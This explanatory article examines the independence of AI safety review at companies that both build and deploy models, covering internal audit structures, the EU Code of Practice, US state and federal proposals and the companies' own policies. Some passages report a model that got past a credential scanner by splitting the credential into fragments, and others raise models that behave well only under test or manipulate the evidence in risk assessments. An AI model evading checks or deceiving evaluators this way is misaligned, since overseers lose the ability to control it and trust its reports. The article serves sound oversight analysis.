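# Independence of safety review when the same company builds and deploys an AI model

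## Who builds, who deploys and who reviews

Independence in safety review is the degree to which the people who judge an AI model's risks are free of the people who build and sell it. The leading AI companies build, sell and review their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train their models, use them internally, sell access to them and decide at each step whether the risk is acceptable. A company that both develops a model and deploys it, internally or in products, is an integrated company. Self-review is the assessment of a model's risks by people who work for the company that built it.

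These reviews mostly concern severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation of the public and loss of human control over a model. It covers harms such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

### One model from training to release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, went through the usual stages in early 2026. A developer trains a model on a large body of text, then shapes its behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. Development-side review assesses risk during this training and testing, before anyone uses the model for real work. Reviewers look for the most a determined person could get the model to do and whether it tends to deceive. They often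 test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the refusals and filters of a public product. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic gave such a version of Mythos Preview to people working on virology protocols and compared them with people who had an older model or none.

Review at this stage can also change training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff hardened the research environments and extended monitoring, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, according to a company statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

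*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". This often happens before public release. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview for signs that the model would act against its developers' intentions, and opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. It announced the model publicly six weeks later, on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months in 2022 and 2023 before releasing it.

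From this point, the company also needs deployment-side review, which assesses the risks of using the model, given its safeguards, users and monitoring, before and after release. Internal use can also pose serious risks. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the systems that test models for safety, and that staff may use versions without the public filters.

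Release raises different problems because people outside the company now use the model. Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, as it explained in the model's system card (its published test report). In June 2026 the company split a successor into Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it described as configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant blocks lifted. A development-side finding about what the underlying model can do applies to both, but the deployment-side judgement has to differ because the users and safeguards differ.

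| Step | Development-side review asks | Deployment-side review asks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | What is the most this model can do? Is it safe to go on training? | Who will use it, and which safeguards must be ready by then? |
| Internal deployment | Is the version that staff will use the one that testers examined? | Which systems can the model reach? Who watches it, and can they stop it? |
| Public release | Has later training added abilities or changed behaviour? | Do the filters hold against hostile users? Do reports from use call for a pause or a recall? |

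Good safety work during development cannot replace safety work during deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long, unsupervised tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. In one case, after a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two fragments and reassembled them while its program ran, so the whole string never reached the scanner. Each step could pass inspection alone. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access. The account is OpenAI's own and can cover only the failures that somebody noticed, but a company has little reason to invent a gap in its own tests. Similarly, Anthropic's monitoring of internal deployment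 caught rare misbehaviour by Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

### One company or a chain of companies

Many organisations that use AI did not build it. Suppose a hospital buys access to a model and turns it into a tool that drafts doctors' notes. The developer reviews the model, and the hospital reviews the tool. The hospital's reviewers know much less about the model's training, but they don't work for the developer, their employer suffers if the tool fails, and they can recommend another supplier. Mythos Preview also went to outside organisations through Project Glasswing, the defensive programme, whose partners include Amazon Web Services, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported.

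When the same company builds and deploys a model, its deployment reviewers don't work for a separate employer, but they have more information. They can ask the people who trained the model what went into it, and can get a fault fixed by retraining where a customer could only add a filter. When separate firms build and deploy a model, each may assume that the other has tested for a given danger. The integrated arrangement therefore has some advantages, but it lacks a party with both the power to reject a model and a separate reason to do so.

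Internal deployment is the extreme case, because there is no buyer. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have weaker incentives to make these models safe, because reputation and customer demand put less pressure on them. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on such models.

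### The three lines model

Banks and other large firms commonly divide duties using the three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The model separates those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal audit. A new version replaced the previous paper on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, found the core structure unchanged.

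The first line consists of the managers and staff who deliver the product and are responsible for its risks. At an AI company, these are the researchers who train a model and the engineers who connect its filters. When an engineer sets up a new channel for conversations with the model, part of the job is making sure the filters run on it.

Specialists in the second line advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team did this in a 2025 pilot, when it reviewed a draft report on the risks of the company's models. Anthropic gave the team and METR, an outside evaluator, evidence that was not in the report. In their reviews, both agreed with the report's assessment of the overall risk level but doubted some of its argument and evidence.

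Internal audit, the third line, is a company's own assurance team, which reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. An auditor might list every channel that carries conversations with a model, compare the list with the filter's records, and tell the board about any channel that has no records. The auditor would not usually repeat a biology test.

The lines are roles, not departments, so a single team can hold duties in both the first and the second. The IIA wrote, in the version that preceded the 2026 statement, that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit is independent of management because the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets the auditor without management present. Auditors also have free access to people and data, and they decline to vouch for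 work they recently ran. These safeguards protect auditors from managers but do not separate them from the company, so an audit by the company's own staff is still self-review.

### How a reviewer can depend on the reviewed

A reviewer can be independent in one respect and dependent in five others, so the kinds of dependence need separate names.

The reporting line is the most visible influence on a reviewer's independence. Anyone who can overrule a reviewer or change the reviewer's task has power over the finding. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, staff experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and decide on the deployment plans that follow from it.

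Pay and equity can influence a reviewer without any instruction from management. A reviewer who owns shares, for example, may lose money when a finding delays a launch. Career dependence works more slowly. An employee may want a post on the product team next year, and an outside reviewer may want another contract. Under Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals on the job may have a financial interest in Anthropic, a condition that an Anthropic employee with shares would not meet. The individuals also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company, and the reviewing team should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue.

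A reviewer can also depend on the company's timetable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead, and calls the conflict of interest structural. The schedule can narrow a review even if nobody pressures the team. A team that receives the final model three days before launch can run only the tests that fit in that time.

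The people who pick the tests, set the pass mark and interpret ambiguous scores determine much of the result before a reviewer begins. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That is reasonable, given how imperfect the tests are, but it gives whoever weighs the evidence a lot of discretion.

Outside reviewers find it hardest to escape their dependence on the company for data. They can examine only the logs, documents and model versions they are given, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values outside evaluation because it is free of commercial and contractual ties to developers, but acknowledges that evaluators need the developers' permission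 and access to their models. An internal auditor usually has access to the data but is paid by the company.

### Why dependence matters among honest people

Some of these ties could tempt a reviewer to keep quiet. Even if every reviewer reported every fault they found, dependence would still make a second review less useful, because a second review helps only when it finds faults that the first one missed.

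Let each of two reviewers miss a given fault with probability m, and let r be the correlation between their misses: 0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if the reviewers always miss together. The probability that both miss the fault is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

The first term is the result for independent events. The second is the covariance, which equals r times m(1 − m), the variance of a single hit-or-miss outcome. The formula gives the same answer as if the second reviewer copied the first reviewer's result a fraction r of the time and reviewed independently otherwise.

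Suppose each reviewer misses 20 out of 100 faults (m = 0.2). If their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 faults the first missed, and 4 get past both. If r = 0.5, the second catches only 8, and 12 get past both. With r still at 0.5, each reviewer would have to cut their miss rate from 20% to about 7% to bring that back down to 4. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any company, but the same effect can leave a firm with little gain from adding competent reviewers.

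Two reviewers who rely on the same data are more likely to miss the same fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a fault that lasted eleven months. The setting that stopped the filter from blocking conversations also stopped it from logging them, so two careful reviewers who both started from the filter's logs would have found nothing wrong.

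Shared tests can also lead reviewers to miss the same problems. If ten teams had run OpenAI's older test suite on its long-running model, all ten would have missed the problems that appeared in use. Shared assumptions have the same effect, such as assumptions about which systems to review or that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them would mislead every reviewer who relies on observing it in tests. AI tools may become another common source of error. Anthropic anticipates models that do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and are capable of manipulating the evidence, so two human reviewers could end up relying on the same corrupted source.

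A common employer tends to raise r unless someone works to keep it down, because colleagues read the same documents, learn the same methods and talk to each other. But the employer alone does not determine r. An outsider who reruns the company's tests on the company's logs may add less than an employee who writes a new test and goes back to the raw records.

### The case for self-review

The people who built a model know where to look for problems, such as training data that might have taught it something dangerous, an earlier version that behaved oddly, or a test that gives unreliable scores. They can also check the model before outsiders can. Staff checked Mythos Preview in the 24 hours before internal use, and an outsider could have done this only by already being inside the company. A decision to pause training has to come from people who can see the training.

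A company's own staff can also act faster than outside reviewers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, which leaves little time to negotiate a contract with an outsider, clear them for access and teach them the systems. When OpenAI's long-running model began to evade its restrictions, the company's own staff could shut off access, write new tests and retrain it.

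The last argument for in-house review is secrecy. A full review may involve model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), unpatched software flaws or details of weapons tests. Gomez and colleagues accept that an in-house audit exposes less of this material than a fully outsourced one, but is somewhat less independent. Delaney and colleagues would have companies describe their defences against malicious insiders to regulators in confidence, because a public description could help insiders get around them.

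These arguments are not equally strong. Early access is a strong reason for the company to review its own model first, but no reason for its review to be the last. Expertise depends partly on the number of reviewers, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* counts thousands of outsiders willing to test models, far more than any company employs to do so. Secrecy is a good reason to limit what reviewers publish, but a weaker reason to limit who can examine the model if Charnock and colleagues are right that assessors working inside the company could see more than outside testers do today, under tighter security.

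## What the law asks of an evaluation and of the evaluator

Every law discussed below allows a company that both builds and deploys a model to review that model itself. The laws differ on whether an outsider must also review it, what the outsider examines and who is told the result. The European Union has the most detailed rules. In the United States, three states (California, New York and Illinois) regulate the largest developers. Members of Congress have proposed a bill that would go further, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

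### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The article does not require the provider to bring in an outsider. A recital (an explanatory note at the head of the Act) mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which leaves the choice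 largely to the provider.

The provision for outside evaluators is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the European Commission published in July 2025. Article 55 lets providers rely on the Code to show compliance until formal European standards exist, and a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues tie each commitment in the safety and security chapter to Article 55, but add that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had breached Article 55 even if it had kept every commitment. A company that didn't sign might satisfy Article 55 without an outside evaluator if it could persuade the Commission that its own testing was good enough.

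Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code when it opened in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers over these models started on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and make a provider restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. How well the Commission can use these powers depends a good deal on its staff. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the online copy published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes a statement from the chairs who led the drafting. They wanted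 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. They had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would fall under these rules, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

### Who answers for risk inside the company

Signatories must define four responsibilities for systemic risk and allocate them across the organisation. The Code includes an example arrangement, and the regulator presumes that a company that adopts the whole arrangement has met this commitment. The arrangement closely follows the three lines model.

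| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement | Counterpart in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the risk | Executives who also run research or product development | First line |
| Supporting and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development | Second line |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function or equivalent | Third line |
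| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board |

The monitoring rule is the most useful in the table because it keeps risk assessment away from executives with a product to launch. But the risk officer and the head of product may still report to the same chief executive and own shares in the company.

The general duty is looser than the model arrangement. It lists five levels at which a company should allocate responsibility: the supervisory board, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as internal audit, and external assurance providers such as third-party auditors. The last two are each qualified by the words "if available", so a company without an internal audit function is not obliged to create one. Somebody must still assure the board that the risk process is adequate, but this wording allows the safety team that designed the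 process to do so. In that case, the company would lose the presumption of compliance and have to defend its own arrangement to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The assurance requirement is even lighter for smaller companies, whose boards can meet it by periodically assessing the process themselves, for example when they approve the yearly review of the company's safety framework.

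### The outside evaluator and the two exemptions

The Code is stricter about testing the model itself. Appendix 3.5 requires that qualified independent external evaluators, as well as the signatory's own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. Four risks are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

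An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for management, and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. An evaluator paid a fee for one job would probably qualify. One that earns most of its income from a single developer would have much more difficulty qualifying, but the Code sets no limit on that share.

The evaluators must get adequate access, information and time. Access can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Information can include relevant training data and earlier test results. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission. A company that could see the tests might train its model to pass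 them.

A company can skip the outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The company must foresee no materially different route to harm, and the new model must score no higher on quick benchmark tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption is sensible for a small update, since another month of testing would probably find little.

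But the company makes the comparison itself, and nothing guarantees that an outsider ever tested the reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A later model can also serve if it has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has received its report. Suppose outsiders test model A, and the company then exempts model B from outside testing because it is only slightly more capable. Once B has completed the rest of the assessment, the company can use it as the reference for model C. The company must justify each step to the AI Office and allow a margin for uncertainty, so a large jump in capability couldn't escape outside testing this way, but a series of small ones could.

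The other exemption applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The company must have started its search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days. A company that began its search only when the model was ready would need about four weeks for the call and another four for the tests, or about half that interval.

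This exemption is defensible because few organisations can test for nuclear or biological risk, and without it those few could block any release. But it weakens a company's incentive to find an evaluator. A company may offer terms that no evaluator accepts, and it then judges for itself how much the extra uncertainty matters. As a check, the company must justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report, the document on each model's risks that it must give the AI Office.

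Even when outsiders test a model, the company decides what happens to it. The company writes the criteria for acceptable risk and applies them. If the risk is unacceptable by those criteria, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. In the Model Report, it must explain whether and how the outside evaluators' findings informed the decision, and include any reports they wrote, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office gets the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The company must normally submit it by the day of release, but a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to complete it, by which time the public may have had the model for three weeks.

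### Models, systems and the weeks before release

The chapter covers AI models but not AI systems, which are the products companies make by adding filters, tools and an interface to a model. This distinction is awkward for a company that both builds and deploys a model, because many of its safeguards are in the system.

The drafters made much of the review of deployment part of the assessment of the model. Companies should take account of the software around the model as far as they can reasonably foresee it. Their tests must match the expected conditions of use, including the tools the model will have, and must check whether safeguards withstand attack. A company that runs products on its own model must also monitor the model inside those products after release.

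The chapter does not require an independent check of the deployment itself. An outside evaluator could test a model and its biology filter thoroughly and never learn that one channel of conversations bypassed the filter, as Anthropic's contractor chats did. After release, the company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These are good terms for studying a model, but they don't let an evaluator see the company's logs or filter settings.

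The timing of the full assessment also leaves a gap for internal deployment. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer, and a signatory may not proceed with use unless it finds the risk acceptable. But the full assessment, which requires the outside evaluators, need only be completed before the model goes on the market. Until then, the company may rely on lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, and these need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and a company could use a similar model internally for that long before any outsider had to examine it.

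### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws rely mainly on public disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Their report on each new model must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, a requirement they could meet by reporting that none did.

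SB 53 covers internal deployment. Any assessment a large developer makes of catastrophic risk from internal use is self-review, but the developer must send a summary of it to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law also protects whistleblowers, requires reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

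New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework, but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York has already opened registration for the developers it covers. Neither California nor New York requires companies to hire an auditor.

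Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The delay gives companies time to prepare and auditors time to learn a field that barely exists, but it also means that no state will require a developer to undergo an outside audit before 2028.

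Congress could postpone that date. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). If Congress passed such a clause in 2027 and it covered SB 315, the first Illinois audits could be delayed until 2030.

### Following the framework or being safe

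A stand-alone federal bill grew out of that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte and colleagues from both parties introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the bill's third-party reviews in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill's prospects are uncertain. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

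The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is worth studying whether or not it passes, because it contains two separate duties to bring in outsiders. One concerns whether a company has followed its own rules, and the other whether the risk is acceptable.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Central question | Has the company followed its published framework? | Do a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk? |
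| Companies covered, by totals over three years | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |
| Who does it | A competent third party that the company retains | An organisation with a federal licence that the company retains |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The company | The company and the Commerce Department together |

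Suppose a company's framework requires staff to run a biology test before release and treat a score above 60 as dangerous. The model scores 40 and the company releases it. A compliance auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, recorded the score correctly and had the right executive sign the decision. These checks don't show whether 60 was a sensible limit, or whether the test measures anything that would help a person make a weapon.

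If a framework had required only OpenAI's older tests, an auditor could have confirmed full compliance while the company's long-running model bypassed its restrictions. A framework that leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment" of the evidence is even harder to audit, because almost any decision is consistent with it. Companies may even do better in compliance audits by promising less, since a vague commitment is hard to break. The bill addresses this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

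A compliance audit catches failures that safety experts may overlook, such as a test that staff skipped or a safeguard that was documented but never implemented. Its findings are also fairly definite, so two competent auditors should usually agree.

Under the bill's audit rules, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets timely, unredacted access to the records, staff and systems that the work reasonably requires, though the company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security details if it explains why. The bill is unclear about which version the government sees. One clause has the company send the redacted audit report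 to the Commerce Department, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the company redacts for publication. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, and each day counts as a separate violation.

Verification is more ambitious, because the verifier assesses whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, for internal use as well as public release. The verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access, so the government at least learns if the company withheld records. The report goes to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't soften it before the government sees it. The company then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier has another 7 days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.

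If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. For less urgent failings, the bill lets later regulations determine when a company must take corrective action. A verifier's criticism of these failings, which could vary widely in severity, might therefore have little immediate effect.

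The standard is hard to apply because weighing a model's expected benefits against a small chance of mass death involves large uncertainties and much moral judgement, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree. Applicants for a licence propose their own benchmarks and methods, which the department must find adequate. Companies choose among the licensed verifiers, so they may come to favour the most lenient. But a verifier can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Because verifiers have broad immunity from lawsuits, the licence may be the main thing they stand to lose. The risk of losing it gives them a reason to report problems early, and perhaps to report too many.

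There may also be too few verifiers at first. Under the American bill, the duty would start only a year after the department licenses the first verifier with capacity to take on a client. The EU instead exempts companies that can't find an evaluator, letting them release the model and allow for the uncertainty themselves.

The Code of Practice falls between the bill's two duties. Its outside evaluators measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, which goes beyond checking compliance. But the company still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

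### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Under the terms in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company commits to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
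- an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that hears from the teams and auditors

This resembles the three lines model with an added outside auditor who also reports to the board. The auditor's task is closer to a compliance audit than to verification, and controls can operate as the company intended but still be too weak.

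The accord is voluntary and, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that turning the steps into law later may make sense. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to. In the same article, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to put so much faith in self-policing, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks.

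*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three commitments the companies agreed to meet by 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

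Under this schedule, the companies hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. This could work well if the auditors expose weak standards early, but if they help write the standards, they will later be auditing their own advice. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline in the accord before anyone outside had assessed a single control. These accounts also don't mention a definition of independence, a rule on fees or a duty to publish.

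The administration has worked on a separate framework for vetting models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the administration has no plans to publish this one. The participating companies will know what the government looks for, but the public will not be able to tell how hard it is to pass.

### Six tests for an evaluation

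These texts differ in legal force and in how much they let the company decide, but together they provide six questions to ask about any safety evaluation. The answers here use the strictest workable rule from each text.

1. **Who evaluates?** The evaluator should have no stake in the company and no manager there who can change the finding. The EU Code's definition of independence is the fullest, and the FRONTIER Act adds that the company may hold no financial interest in the evaluator either.
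2. **When?** The evaluation should come before the decision it is meant to inform, with about 20 business days for the work. For a powerful model, that decision may be the one to let staff use it.
3. **With what access?** Evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards to judge a model, and the records, staff and live systems to judge a deployment. Their report should disclose anything the company withheld.
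4. **Who pays?** The company usually will. Its payment should not depend on the findings, and the evaluator should disclose its other sources of income.
5. **Who receives the result?** A regulator should get the full report at the same time as the company, and the board should hear from the evaluator directly. The public version can leave out dangerous details if the company explains each omission.
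6. **What follows from a bad result?** The company should have to respond by a fixed date, and the evaluator should judge the response. Somebody outside the company needs the power to stop the model if the danger is serious enough.

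## What AI companies disclose about their internal review

Most of what outsiders know about safety review inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. A safety framework sets out who should test a model, who should challenge the results and who decides. It is good evidence of how a company designed its process, but it doesn't prove that anyone followed it under the pressure of a launch. Outsiders can check that only by comparing the company's announcements with its written rules, or by finding a witness, such as a director who testified in court or an evaluator who saw internal drafts.

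The review designs that companies publish have become more specific over time. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three companies, all of which said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish enough detail for a reader to trace most of a decision from first test to final approval.

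### Anthropic: from test to approval

Several teams test Anthropic's models. The company's *Voluntary commitments* mentions a Frontier Red Team and an Alignment Science team, which publish some of their findings, and a Safeguards team, which works with outside experts to test the models on topics covered by its usage policy.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, these two receive the criticism along with the report. They then send both, with their decision, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body described below.

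Sending the criticism up with the report is a useful rule because the staff who drafted the report can't leave out objections. But the policy doesn't specify who must supply the criticism, or require them to be independent of the people who built the model.

Some evidence suggests that internal criticism happens and has an effect. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* says the company edited the text after its Stress-Testing Team and METR reviewed it, and asked both whether its redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also gave the Stress-Testing Team the redacted passages of its 2026 report on Mythos Preview. The best confirmation comes from METR, an outside reviewer, whose *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of Anthropic's internal review among the evidence METR used to examine the February 2026 risk report.

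The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, makes judgement calls about what the policy means, proposes changes to it, checks major contracts against it, and receives staff reports of possible violations. In the terms of the three lines model, the officer both owns the risk and oversees it. The policy requires only that the officer be a designated member of staff, so a head of research could hold the post.

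Anthropic has some safeguards against misuse of this position. Staff can report violations anonymously, and they can send their reports to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. Complaints about the officer's conduct must go to at least one director. The board receives quarterly updates on reported violations, including those Anthropic could not substantiate.

Anthropic also lets a large part of its workforce read the final assessment. At least 200 employees receive it without redactions, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with very few. An engineer who knows that a filter doesn't work as described could catch an error that a small review team would miss, though all these readers depend on Anthropic for their pay.

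About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This check resembles the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act and has the same limits.

### How the rules change between training and release

Under Anthropic's policy, the timing of risk reports depends on the calendar and on deployment, not on stages of training. The company publishes a report every three to six months explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the development plans that follow. A model still in training and not yet in use may have no formal assessment of its own under this policy.

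Anthropic plans to monitor development more closely. It wants to keep logs of all critical development activity and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles. The logs would help a reviewer reconstruct what happened but would not give the reviewer power to stop it.

Disclosure about internal deployment depends mainly on the company's own judgement. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those it has already analysed in public. Staff may use the model during those 30 days. The 24-hour check of Mythos Preview was better timed because it took place before staff began using the model, although a day is short for such a capable model.

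The next risk report must also discuss whether any decision to deploy such a model between reports still seems reasonable given what the company has learned since. Such reviews are common in medicine and aviation and help people make better decisions later, but they offer little protection if the first decision causes serious harm.

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model to the public. It must add a separate risk analysis only if it determines that the new model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision at each stage, and in most cases the board learns of it afterwards.

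### When rivals' models become a reason to proceed

Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, changed what happens after a bad finding. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

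That argument is serious and could turn out to be correct, but it also makes the internal reviewers' job harder. A reviewer could point to a threshold and a missing safeguard under the old policy, but may have to argue under the new one that the risks outweigh the benefits while rivals are building similar models. That leaves the chief executive far more room to disagree.

Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve a risk report if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already impose much of the risk. The policy doesn't specify who decides how heavily a report relies on that argument.

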